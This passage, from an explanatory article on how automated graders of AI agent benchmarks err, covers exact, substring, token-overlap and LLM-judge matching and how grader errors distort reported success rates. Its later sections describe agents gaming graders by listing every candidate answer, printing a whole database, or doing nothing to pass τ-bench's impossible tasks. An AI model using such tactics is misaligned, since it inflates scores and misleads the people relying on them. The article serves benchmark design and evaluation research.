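# How reliable are automated graders of AI agents? Extra content, missed paraphrases and the effect of answer-matching rules on reported scores

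## What does an automated grader do, and what happens to a score when it errs?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It ends with an answer or a changed environment, such as an edited file or a new row in a database. Researchers and companies measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks such as fixing a reported bug or computing a statistic from an attached table. For each task, the benchmark's builders store a reference answer or a description of the correct final state of the environment. The agent attempts every task, and a grader compares each result with the reference and returns a pass or a fail. The agent's reported success rate is the share of passes.

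A careful human reading of the trajectory (the record of the agent's steps) is still the usual standard for checking automated graders. But human grading is slow, and developers want a new score every time they change something, so they usually use an automated grader. This is either a program that applies a fixed matching rule or an LLM judge, a large language model that reads the result and gives a verdict. Both make mistakes, and their wrong verdicts are counted in the success rate.

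Grading is only one place where a score can go wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat a score as the output of a pipeline that runs from the tasks to the published average. One task they examined required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Every agent fails that task because the task itself is faulty. A grading error in the narrower sense occurs when a result could be right or wrong and the grader gives the wrong verdict.

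### Why agent results are hard to grade

On a multiple-choice test, the grader only has to check whether the model's letter matches the one in the answer key. Agents return free text, lists, code, files and altered databases, which are harder to check. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the term "outcome validity" to mean that the grader passes a result if and only if the agent completed the task. They assessed ten popular agent benchmarks in detail and found that seven fell short of this standard.

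One difficulty in grading an agent is deciding what to check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which might tell the customer that the flight is booked when the booking database holds no reservation. A grader that reads the last message would score that run differently from one that queries the database. Benchmarks differ in which part of the agent's work they check. According to Dong and colleagues, the grader for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop-computer tasks, inspects the final state of the virtual machine. The grader for WorkArena, which is built on office software, checks particular fields in particular records, and the one for AssistantBench, which consists of questions about the open web, compares the agent's answer with a stored one.

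Many tasks also have more than one right result. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, where the agent must write a database query to find the country with the smallest population. One correct query returns every country tied for last place, and another returns just one of them. A grader that compares the output of the agent's query with that of the reference query can fail either. Differences in numerical precision can cause the same problem. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research results, Anthropic found a grader that penalized "96.12" because the reference was "96.124991…".

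Finding the answer in an agent's output can be the hardest part of grading. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) ran LAMBDA, an automated data-analysis system, on 153 questions that each had a single number as the reference answer. LAMBDA's output mixes code, tables and commentary, and often ends with numbered suggestions for next steps. A human annotator read the full transcripts and counted 72 right answers, a true success rate of 47%. Zheng and Hsu then graded the same output in three ways. A strict grader passed 19 tasks when it took the last number in the text as the answer. The same strict comparison passed 62 when the program first found the passage that shared the most words with the question and took its candidate numbers from there. Adding a language model that read the whole output and picked out the intended answer raised the count to 70.

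So the same outputs from one agent had a reported success rate of 12%, 41% or 46%. Very little of that spread comes from differences in what counts as equal to the reference. Zheng and Hsu say that once someone has found the candidate answer, deciding whether it matches is usually easy, and that "the richer the output, the harder it is to grade".

### The four possible verdicts

A result is right or wrong, and the grader passes or fails it, so there are four cases. The table's numbers come from an imaginary run of 100 tasks, which the rest of this section also uses.

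| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is right** | true positive (32) | false negative (8) |
| **Result is wrong** | false positive (3) | true negative (57) |

Both kinds of error occur in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of ordinary websites. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues report a false positive on this task, in which the LLM judge passed an agent that gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which total 53. Dong and colleagues describe a false negative, in which the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed all five posts recommending a single book among the top ten in a forum.

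A common cause of false positives is over-generation, where the agent gives more answers, items or text than the task calls for and some of it matches the reference. In an example from *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the question is who won the 1994 World Cup, the reference is "Brazil", and the agent answers "Brazil and Italy". A rule that only looks for the word "Brazil" passes this answer, but *DeepSearchQA* counts it as a failure because the agent did not commit to an answer.

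A grader is wrong here when it disagrees with a competent person who can see the whole trajectory, though such people sometimes disagree with each other too. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 web-agent trajectories as successful or not. When a second annotator relabeled one agent's trajectories on WebArena, the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time, so any "true" success rate is somewhat uncertain.

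### From error rates to the reported score

Three quantities fix the reported rate. Let $s$ be the true success rate, $\alpha$ the false positive rate (the share of wrong results that the grader passes) and $\beta$ the false negative rate (the share of right results that it fails). Of all tasks, a share $s$ has right results, and the grader passes $1-\beta$ of those. The remaining share, $1-s$, has wrong results, and the grader passes $\alpha$ of those. Adding the two gives the reported rate $m$:

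$$m = s(1-\beta) + (1-s)\alpha$$

This is an old result in statistics. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it as the classical misclassification relationship. Solving it for $s$ gives a way to correct for grader error, which a later section covers.

For example, an agent might solve 40% of its tasks and have a grader that wrongly passes 5% of the unsolved tasks ($\alpha = 0.05$) and wrongly fails 20% of the solved ones ($\beta = 0.20$). The grader passes 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 of all tasks correctly and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 wrongly, so the reported rate is 0.35, five percentage points below the true rate. The table shows this example as counts.

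The same grader can also raise a score. If an agent solves only 5% of a hard benchmark, the grader correctly passes 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 of the results and wrongly passes 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the reported rate is 8.75%, or 1.75 times the true rate. Because a hard benchmark produces far more wrong results than right ones, a false positive rate that barely affects the score on an easy benchmark can supply more than half of it on a hard one. An agent that solves nothing still has a reported rate of $\alpha$, and an agent that solves everything cannot score above $1-\beta$, here 80%.

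Somewhere in between the errors balance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, locate the point: the reported rate is too high when the true rate lies below

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

and too low when it lies above. For the grader in the example that point is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. Lee and colleagues use a more lenient judge as their illustration, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for which it is 75%. With that judge the agent that truly solves 40% would have a reported 54%. Nobody can tell from a reported score alone which side of the line it is on.

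Grader errors also shrink the reported differences between agents. With the first grader, an agent that truly solves 60% has a reported rate of 50%, so its real lead of 20 points over the 40% agent becomes a reported lead of 15. In general, the reported gap is the real gap multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$, which would leave the order of the two agents unchanged as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1.

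That conclusion assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for both agents, which is probably the weakest assumption in the calculation. Both rates depend on the agent and the tasks as well as the grader. For example, a wordy agent gives a substring rule more chances to find a match than a terse one does. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the assumption on 35 coding agents with three LLM judges and found that it failed for all three. The judges accepted failed code changes more often when they came from more capable agents.

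Zhu and colleagues report an extreme case in the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. There, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the grader passes an agent on these if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that does nothing therefore has a reported success rate of 38%. If doing nothing never counts as solving a task, $\alpha$ for that agent is 0.38, but there is no reason to expect the same value for an agent that attempts the tasks.

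### Grader recall over grader precision

Studies of graders often report a different pair of numbers. Grader precision is the share of the grader's passes that are truly successes. Grader recall is the share of true successes that the grader passes, which is just $1-\beta$. Write TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and the definitions are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

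Divide the second by the first and TP cancels:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN} = \frac{\text{reported rate}}{\text{true rate}}$$

The numerator of the middle fraction is everything the grader passed, and the denominator is everything the agent really solved. A score is therefore too high when the grader's wrong passes outnumber its wrong fails, and too low when its wrong fails outnumber its wrong passes. In the running example, recall is 0.80 and precision is 32/35, or 0.914. Recall divided by precision is 0.875, and multiplying this by the true success rate of 40% gives the reported score of 35%.

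This makes it possible to read the size of the distortion off published figures. Lù and colleagues measured the official rule-based graders of their web benchmarks against the experts and found a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The ratio is 0.67, so over those trajectories the official rules credited the agents with about two thirds of the successes they had earned. In Zheng and Hsu's study none of the three graders passed any of the 81 wrong answers. Precision was 100%, and the reported rate fell short by exactly the recall: 26%, 86% and 97% of the true rate. (No errors in 81 cases is still compatible with a false positive rate of three or four percent, and the single annotator was not blind to the automated grades in the first round of review.)

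A grader can report nearly the right number of successes even when many of its verdicts are wrong. One of the LLM judges that Lù and colleagues tested uses the agent's stated reasoning and actions, along with a caption of the final screen. Its precision was 67.7% and its recall 71.9%, so the ratio of reported to true successes was 1.06. For every 100 true successes, the judge passes about 106 trajectories, of which 34 are failures, and rejects 28 successes. These two kinds of error mostly cancel, so about 62 wrong verdicts change the total by only six.

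*Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020), a paper on estimating how common a class is by counting a classifier's predictions, gives a constructed example of the same effect, in which an imperfect classifier arrives at exactly the correct total of 1,000. Whether the errors cancel depends on the mix of cases. The grader with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.20$ gives the correct score for an agent that solves 20 tasks in 100, since it wrongly passes four and wrongly fails four. If the agent improves to 40, the same grader wrongly passes three and wrongly fails eight, so the score is five points too low.

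Errors that cancel out may do little harm when the verdicts are used only to compute an average. They matter more when the passed trajectories become training examples for the next agent, a use that Lù and colleagues have in mind. With their judge, about a third of those examples would be failures.

An error rate depends on its denominator, so it helps to check which one a published figure uses. In the running example of 100 verdicts, the grader fails 8 of the 40 right results (20%), but those 8 are only 12% of its 65 fail verdicts. It passes 3 of the 60 wrong results (5%), and those 3 are 9% of its 35 passes. An audit of only the failed runs can produce the 12% figure, but the 20% figure also requires some count of the right results that passed.

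### Precision and recall of an answer

The words precision and recall have a second use in this field, for answers that are lists. If a task asks for all countries that meet some condition, let $S$ be the set of items the agent gave and $G$ the set in the reference. Gupta and colleagues score each answer by

$$\text{answer precision} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{answer recall} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

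where $|S \cap G|$ is the number of items in both. If the reference has four countries and the agent lists six, including all four, answer recall is 100% and answer precision is 67%. Both numbers describe one answer to one task. Grader precision and grader recall describe a grader's verdicts over many tasks, and computing them takes a person who knows which results were really right.

An answer's precision can affect the grader's precision. When an agent includes extra items, the precision of its answer falls while recall stays high or rises. A grader that checks only for the reference items still passes such answers. If the task called for only the reference items, each pass is a false positive that lowers the grader's precision.

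## Which matching rules are in use, and what does each accept?

Graders of text answers rely on a handful of matching rules, and the easiest way to compare them is to apply them all to the same answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, give the example task "When was the last time I bought shampoo", which an agent answers by searching a shop's order history. Suppose the account shows four shampoo orders, the latest on 3 November 2022, and the stored reference answer is "3 November 2022". (The dates here are imaginary.) Seven agents might answer:

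- verbatim: "3 November 2022"
- reformatted: "Nov 3, 2022"
- full sentence: "I checked the order history, and you last bought shampoo on 3 November 2022."
- wrong day: "13 November 2022"
- denial: "It was not 3 November 2022."
- two dates: "3 November 2022 or 8 December 2021"
- every date: "27 June 2019, 14 February 2020, 8 December 2021, 3 November 2022"

A person would accept the verbatim, reformatted and full-sentence answers and reject the other four. The agents that gave two dates or every date included the right one but did not say which order was last.

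### Exact match and normalization

Exact match is the strictest rule. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines a candidate answer $c$ as an exact match if and only if $c \in A_r$, where $A_r$ is the set of reference answers. On raw strings, the rule accepts only answers identical to a reference, so an extra period at the end would make a correct answer fail.

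Graders therefore usually normalize both strings first, commonly by ignoring capitalization and removing punctuation and articles. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) traces this method to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants, has a more elaborate version. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, call it "quasi exact match", and it depends partly on the prompt. The prompt tells the agent to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and then a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. It also rules out units, articles and abbreviations unless the question asks for them. The scoring code that Hugging Face hosts then chooses a comparison according to the form of the reference:

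- If the reference is a number, the code strips dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer, converts it to a number and requires equality. "$1,200" matches 1200, but "1200 dollars" fails because the code cannot convert it.
- If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the code splits both answers at those marks. The two lists must have the same length, and each item must match the item in the same position.
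- Otherwise the code removes spaces, punctuation and capitals from both strings and requires them to be identical. A comment in the code gives "seagull" and "sea gull" as the reason for removing spaces.

On the shampoo question, this code passes the verbatim answer in any capitalization or spacing and fails everything else. Two of the answers it fails are correct, one written as a full sentence and one using the abbreviation "Nov", but GAIA's prompt discourages both forms. The strict rule is workable because the agent is told to write something the program can compare. However, an agent that finds the right date but ignores the format scores zero, the same as one that finds the wrong date. Mialon and colleagues report that models at the level of GPT-4 follow the format easily.

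Small decisions in such code can still produce errors. One sample question in GAIA asks for an astronaut's last name and a number of minutes, separated by a semicolon, and tells the agent to use commas as thousands separators. The reference answer is "White; 5876". If an agent follows the instruction and writes "White; 5,876", the code splits its answer into three items, finds two in the reference, and marks the answer wrong. Normalization can also make the code accept a wrong answer. If the reference were "1.5 m", the code would turn both "1.5 m" and the wrong answer "15 m" into "15m".

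### Substring match

WebArena grades text answers with three functions, and Zhou and colleagues chose one or more for each task. The first, `exact_match`, requires an identical string. They used it where the answer has a standard form, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations.

WebArena's second function, `must_include`, passes any answer that contains the reference. It suits tasks where the wording around the key facts does not matter. For a task that asks for a customer's name and email address, the grader runs `must_include` once for "Sean Miller" and once for the address. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, 176 WebArena tasks use `must_include` and 45 use `exact_match`.

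On the shampoo question, a plain substring rule passes the correct full sentence, but it also passes all four wrong answers. The denial, the two dates and the every-date list all contain the reference, and so does "13 November 2022", because the characters after the "1" are "3 November 2022". The rule still fails "Nov 3, 2022", because it allows extra text around the reference but not a different phrasing of it. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives a similar example, where the reference is "8 September 2010" and lexical matching misses a sentence containing "September 8, 2010".

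The same functions also grade some tasks in which the agent changes a website. One task asks the agent to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The grader finds the latest post, then uses `must_include`, a string rule, to check that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its body contains "a car in NYC". An agent that wrote "Do I need a car in New York City?" in the right forum would fail the second check.

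### Token overlap

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The program splits each answer into tokens, which here are words and numbers, and counts the tokens that the two answers have in common. Token precision is that count divided by the number of tokens in the agent's answer, and token recall is the count divided by the number in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean. For a reference $a$ and a candidate $c$ with tokens $t(a)$ and $t(c)$, it simplifies to

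$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|t(a)\cap t(c)|}{|t(a)|+|t(c)|}$$

If a question has several references, the highest score counts. (Benchmarks of list answers also report an F1, but they compute it from whole items, using the answer precision and answer recall defined earlier.)

The shampoo reference has three tokens. The full sentence has 13 after the program drops "the", including all three from the reference, so its F1 is 6/16, or 0.38. The denial has six tokens, also including all three, so its F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. "Nov 3, 2022" and "13 November 2022" each share two of three tokens with their reference and also score 0.67. The list of every date scores 0.40, slightly more than the correct full sentence. No pass/fail cutoff separates the right answers from the wrong ones in these examples.

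Real answers show the same problem. Bulian and colleagues list a question about the weather in Southern California for which the reference is "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" scores 0.67, although it reverses the meaning. For a question in complexity theory, "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against a different statement, "NP is not equal to co-NP". Equivalent answers can also score zero, as "Napoleon" does against "Napoleon's" and "0.5–1.4 m" does against "50–140 cm". Bulian and colleagues conclude that the scale from 0 to 1 gives a false impression of degrees of correctness, because answers with low nonzero scores are equivalent to the reference about as often as answers with high scores.

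### Numbers, dates and other types

A string rule has no notion that 96.12 is close to 96.125. Numeric tolerance adds one: the grader passes a number $x$ against a reference $r$ if

$$|x-r| \le \tau\,|r|$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted relative error. The CORE-Bench answer that a grader penalized for rounding was off by about 0.005%, so even a tolerance of 0.01% would have passed it.

Some tolerances are much wider. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) reports two scores, one from exact matching of every field and one from an LLM judge that accepts deviations of roughly 1% to 5.5%. That tolerance may be reasonable for an estimate of a country's population, but it would be a poor rule for a count. One of GAIA's sample questions is about how many people enrolled in a clinical trial, and the reference answer is 90. With a tolerance of 5.5%, any whole number from 86 to 94 would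 pass. Even 1% is too wide for years, because it would accept anything from 2002 to 2042 in place of 2022.

Typed comparison avoids this by parsing both answers as dates, numbers or lists and comparing the resulting values under a rule suited to the type. A date parser converts "Nov 3, 2022" and "3 November 2022" to the same day, and "13 November 2022" to a different one. It needs a convention for strings like "3/11/2022", which means 3 November to a British reader and March 11 to an American one.

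A strict parser also requires the answer to be a date and nothing more. It therefore rejects the denial, the two dates and the list, but also the correct full sentence. The program could search the sentence for a date instead, but then it has to determine which date the agent meant, which Zheng and Hsu found was the hard part of grading. Another option is to make the agent put its answer in a labeled field, as *WebArena Verified* does in its replacement for WebArena's substring checks.

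### TimeWarp's verifiers

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) combines most of these ideas in one grader. The benchmark has 231 goals, which agents attempt on older and newer designs of the same websites. Each goal has its own verifier, which uses one or more of five functions: `exact_match`, `must_include`, `must_exclude`, `number_match` and `list_match`. An answer has to satisfy every function in the verifier.

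The verifier first normalizes the answer. It converts accented letters and typographic quotation marks to plain ones, ignores capitalization, collapses repeated spaces, and strips formatting marks and punctuation at the edges. It then matches the reference answer only at word boundaries, so "10" does not match inside "100". For numeric answers, it can parse "57.7 million", "13th" and "thirteen", and it requires exact equality unless the task specifies a tolerance. A verifier can also include a list of alternative answers or a pattern that covers many phrasings. For yes/no questions, it can check only the first sentence, so that a word in the later explanation does not change the verdict.

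On the shampoo question, matching at word boundaries is enough to reject "13 November 2022". Listing "Nov 3, 2022" as an alternative lets the reformatted answer pass. Using `must_exclude` on the other three order dates rejects both the two-date answer and the full list. The denial still passes because it contains the reference and no forbidden date.

However, each exclusion can also make the verifier fail correct answers. If the other dates were forbidden, it would fail an agent that wrote "3 November 2022; the order before that was on 8 December 2021", which is correct and arguably more helpful than the date alone. Forbidding the word "not" would catch the denial but also fail "3 November 2022, not 8 December 2021". Ishmam and Marino audited the whole dataset for such cases.

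Writing a separate small program for every question is laborious, so they used language models for much of the work. One model drafted each verifier along with three right answers and three plausible wrong ones, and another tried to write answers that the verifier would misjudge. An automatic check then ran each verifier on its own examples and on reference answers from other tasks, which the verifier had to reject. The authors reviewed the flagged cases, corrected five reference answers and left two subjective goals to an LLM judge.

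The finished verifiers agreed with GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, on 99.87% of a set of saved trajectories, but this is limited evidence that they are reliable. The agent that produced the trajectories had received human-edited plans and the desired outcome of each task, so its wording may have stayed unusually close to the references. The judge also counted only 11 of the 768 runs as failures, so the verifiers had few chances to pass a wrong answer, and a verifier that passed everything would have agreed with the judge 98.57% of the time.

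### From matching words to judging meaning

Question-answering researchers knew about these problems long before web agents existed. Bulian and colleagues quote Voorhees and Tice, who in 2000 suggested grading with string patterns and warned that it was "quite difficult to determine automatically" whether a difference between two strings mattered. Kamalloo and colleagues describe CuratedTREC, a dataset from that period whose reference answers are regular expressions, patterns that can each match many different strings.

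Exact match and token F1 later became the standard measures. They worked tolerably while systems mostly copied short spans from a passage, because the copied span often had the same words as the reference. They worked less well as systems started writing their own answers.

Bulian and colleagues replaced the test of whether two strings are the same with a test of whether one answer could stand in for the other. Under their definition, a candidate must contain at least the relevant information in the reference, given the question and its context, and must not add misleading or excessive superfluous information. The relation is asymmetric because a candidate may add useful detail but may not omit relevant information. It also depends on the question, so "secondary school" is an acceptable substitute for "secondary school teachers" if the question asked which types of teachers are retiring.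 The two-date shampoo answer fails under this definition because the second date is misleading.

Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human ratings of whether pairs of answers were equivalent. Raters judged 55% of the pairs that were not exact matches to be equivalent, so a string mismatch was weak evidence of a wrong answer. The team then trained a small language model, BEM, to predict the ratings, and found that it approximated human judgment better than token F1 did.

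A year later, Kamalloo and colleagues tested large language models under the old rules. They ran 12 systems on 301 factual questions and had two people judge the answers, with a third settling disagreements. InstructGPT, an early chat-style model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment with no example answers in its prompt. DPR, an older system that extracts its answers from retrieved passages, scored 45.9% by exact match and 58.8% by human judgment. InstructGPT therefore trailed DPR by 33 points under exact match but led by about 13 under human judgment. Many of the mismatches were simple, such as the answer "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the reference was "1995".

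Graders that compare meaning came closer to the human totals, but they made errors on the long answers that exact match had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues identified 47 wrong InstructGPT answers with unsupported content. BEM accepted 18 of them, GPT-4 accepted 9, and InstructGPT accepted 30 when used to judge its own answers.

### Asking a model whether two answers agree

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference and the agent's answer, and decides whether the answer means the same thing as the reference. This avoids having to list every acceptable variant in advance. In an example from Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", but an agent might answer "the FBI" or "F.B.I." instead.

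WebArena's third function, `fuzzy_match`, is an LLM judge. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to help a teacher grade a student, told it that the student might use different wording, and asked for a verdict of correct, incorrect or partially correct. Only "correct" counts as a pass. They used this function mainly where the format of the answer could vary; for example, "2h58min" might appear as "2:58".

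They checked 40 verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. They also generated 900 examples with dates and 900 with durations, each in varying formats, and GPT-4 judged all of them correctly. This is good evidence that the judge would recognize "Nov 3, 2022". It is weak evidence about denials or multiple candidates, because the wrong answers in the generated test were sampled at random. Zhu and colleagues saw a WebArena judge accept a wrong travel time, and that error was also more than a change of format.

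A judge model's matching rule is in its prompt, and prompts differ on how to treat difficult answers, such as those with extra content. WebArena's prompt has no instruction about extra candidates. In *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, the judge must find the final answer within the agent's reasoning, require the correct unit as well as the value, and deduct points for incorrect additional information. The judge gives a score from 0 to 10, so an answer with two dates might earn partial credit. It must also accept numbers that match "within reasonable precision", which leaves the tolerance to the model.

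### What benchmarks use now

GAIA still uses short answers that suit its strict comparison. The top result on its public test leaderboard, from June 2026, is 93.36%, which means about 20 failures among roughly 300 questions. Even a few wrongly rejected answers would be a noticeable share of those failures.

Search benchmarks have mostly moved to LLM judges. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) follows the method of BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and uses GPT-4.1 to compare the agent's final answer with the reference. Gupta and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge for DeepSearchQA, whose answers are often lists. The judge checks whether each item the agent submitted is equivalent to any item in the reference, and a formula computes the score from those decisions.

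Later work based on WebArena matches answers in different ways. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao et al., 2025) kept all three text functions but added instructions such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words" to tasks meant for exact match. It also replaced the GPT-4 judge with GPT-4o, so `fuzzy_match` has the same name in both benchmarks but uses a different judge. *Surfer 2* kept WebArena's tasks but replaced its string matching with a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges. Voting reduces random variation between runs of the judge, but five copies of one model are likely to share any systematic mistake. *TimeWarp* uses fixed rules for all but two goals, because such rules are cheap and give the same verdict every time.

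### What happens when a rule becomes looser

The table shows how each rule grades the seven shampoo answers. The LLM judge's verdicts assume that it follows its instructions correctly, which real judges do not always do.

| Answer | Right? | Exact match, plain or GAIA's | Substring | Substring at word boundaries | Token F1 | Date parser | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | yes | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 | pass | pass |
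| Reformatted | yes | fail | fail | fail | 0.67 | pass | pass |
| Full sentence | yes | fail | pass | pass | 0.38 | fail | pass |
| Wrong day | no | fail | pass | fail | 0.67 | fail | fail |
| Denial | no | fail | pass | pass | 0.67 | fail | fail |
| Two dates | no | fail | pass | pass | 0.60 | fail | depends on prompt |
| Every date | no | fail | pass | pass | 0.40 | fail | depends on prompt |

Moving from exact match to substring match reduces the false negatives from two to one and raises the false positives from zero to four. The seven answers were chosen to expose weaknesses, so these counts don't show how often agents produce each kind of answer. But if one rule is looser than another, meaning that it passes everything the other passes and possibly more, switching to it cannot add false negatives or remove false positives. Re-grading saved trajectories under a looser rule therefore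 cannot lower the reported success rate.

Whether the looser rule makes fewer mistakes overall depends on how good the agent is. With a true success rate $s$, loosening removes wrong verdicts only if

$$s \times (\text{fall in } \beta) > (1-s) \times (\text{rise in } \alpha)$$

where $\beta$ is the false negative rate and $\alpha$ the false positive rate. Suppose a looser rule cuts $\beta$ from 20% to 5% and raises $\alpha$ from 1% to 5%. For an agent that solves 60% of its tasks, this removes nine wrong verdicts per hundred tasks and adds fewer than two. For an agent that solves 5%, it removes fewer than one and adds almost four. The break-even point is a true success rate of about 21%.

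A looser rule does not always accept more wrong answers. The date parser accepts everything that exact match accepts here, plus the reformatted date, and none of the wrong answers. It does better than the substring rule because it uses the fact that the answer is a date, while the substring rule only allows extra text. Many rule changes make grading looser for some answers and stricter for others. For example, the date parser accepts "Nov 3, 2022" but rejects the full sentence, and the substring rule does the reverse. An LLM judge also accepts some answers that a substring rule rejects and rejects some that it accepts. Replacing one with the other can reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections or increase both, and only a check against human verdicts can show which has happened.

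## Can an agent pass by saying too much?

In the shampoo example, the substring rule passed the agent that listed every order date, because text around the reference answer doesn't affect the verdict. Adding text can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, so an agent unsure of the answer scores at least as well by listing more candidate answers.

### How much a list is worth

Suppose a question has $N$ equally likely candidate answers, exactly one of them is right, and the agent lists $k$ of them. Under substring match,

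$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{k}{N}$$

which reaches 1 when the agent lists all $N$. An agent that has opened the order history but cannot tell which of the four shampoo orders came last passes 25% of the time if it gives one date, 50% of the time if it gives two, and always if it gives all four. Exact match has the same 25% chance for a single date and no chance for a list.

Usually some candidates are more likely to be right than others, and the chance of a pass is the sum of the probabilities of the candidates listed. If an agent's three best guesses are right 40%, 25% and 15% of the time, it passes 40% of tasks by giving only the first. Naming all three doubles its score to 80%, even though the guesses are no more accurate.

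Some tasks require several facts, and WebArena's grader then runs `must_include` once for each. If $m$ of the $N$ candidates are required and the agent lists $k$ at random, it passes with probability

$$\frac{k(k-1)\cdots(k-m+1)}{N(N-1)\cdots(N-m+1)}$$

An agent that lists five of ten candidate facts at random has a 50% chance of passing if one fact is required and a 22% chance if two are. An agent that lists all ten always passes in both cases.

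Listing every candidate answer is easy for an agent in a closed environment, such as a shop's order history or an airline's database, and close to impossible when the answer is a name from the open web. A small number of candidates, $N$, is a problem even without lists, since a guess at a yes/no question is right half the time. Very short reference answers are also risky, because a long response can easily contain one by accident. The string "4", for example, occurs in "14", "2024" and "$45.99".

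### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist addresses these weaknesses with three items specific to substring matching. The grader should handle negations such as "not", an agent should not be able to pass by systematically listing all possible answers, and the reference answers should be complex enough to prevent guessing.

They chose ten benchmarks with open code from those that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 and some that had won academic awards. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench and BIRD test programming, and MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering. Cybench tests cybersecurity, GAIA tests general assistance, and τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld place the agent in a simulated environment. Each benchmark earned a point for every applicable checklist item it satisfied. When the checklist revealed a problem,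 they ran an experiment to measure it.

Only τ-bench and WebArena match substrings. Both failed all three items but passed a separate item on tolerating redundant words. Substring matching explains both results, because a rule that accepts "3 November 2022" within a full sentence also accepts it alongside three other dates. GAIA and Cybench, which tell the agent what format to use and compare its final answer with the reference, passed their items on answer format and guessing.

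### Printing the database on τ-bench

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up or change records in a database. The grader applies two checks, and the agent has to satisfy both:

$$\text{pass} = [\text{final database} = \text{reference database}] \times [\text{messages contain all required text}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. When the agent should refuse a request, the reference database is the unchanged one. Many such tasks have no required text, so the second bracket is 1 whatever the agent writes, even nothing. Other tasks leave the database unchanged but require a short string, such as "4". An agent can satisfy both conditions in these tasks by printing all the data, since reading records does not change them.

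Zhu and colleagues measured both strategies with trivial agents:

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Prints all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| Gain from printing | 2 points | 3.6 points |

The paper's main text attributes a 38% overestimate to trivial references and a separate 40% to agents that list every possible answer. The appendix shows that the 40% is the total score of the agent that prints the data, not the effect of listing alone. The agent would have earned 38 of those 40 points by staying silent, so listing adds 2 points, or one of the 50 airline tasks. In retail, listing accounts for more than a third of the agent's score, but that score is under 10%.

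The large number on τ-bench thus comes from agents that say and do too little. Repeating the test does not expose them. τ-bench also reports the share of tasks that an agent passes on all $k$ attempts. This share usually falls as $k$ grows because real agents are inconsistent, but an agent that does nothing scores 38% for any $k$.

Subtracting 38 points from a published airline score would be wrong, though, because real agents fail some of the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 tasks with the same surrounding software. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 scored 30% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%, and at least seven of the models scored below the do-nothing agent. DeepSeek R1 passed only five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that the do-nothing agent passes. Apart from crashed runs, an agent can fail those tasks only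 by changing the database when the reference requires no change. Real agents' typical mistake on impossible requests was apparently to grant them, which the grader catches.

The grader cannot separate good refusals from lucky ones. An agent that looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and declines gets the same pass as one that never finds the ticket and gives up. The leaderboard does not show how many of Claude Opus 4.1's 27 passes came from giving up this way.

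### WebArena's smaller overestimate

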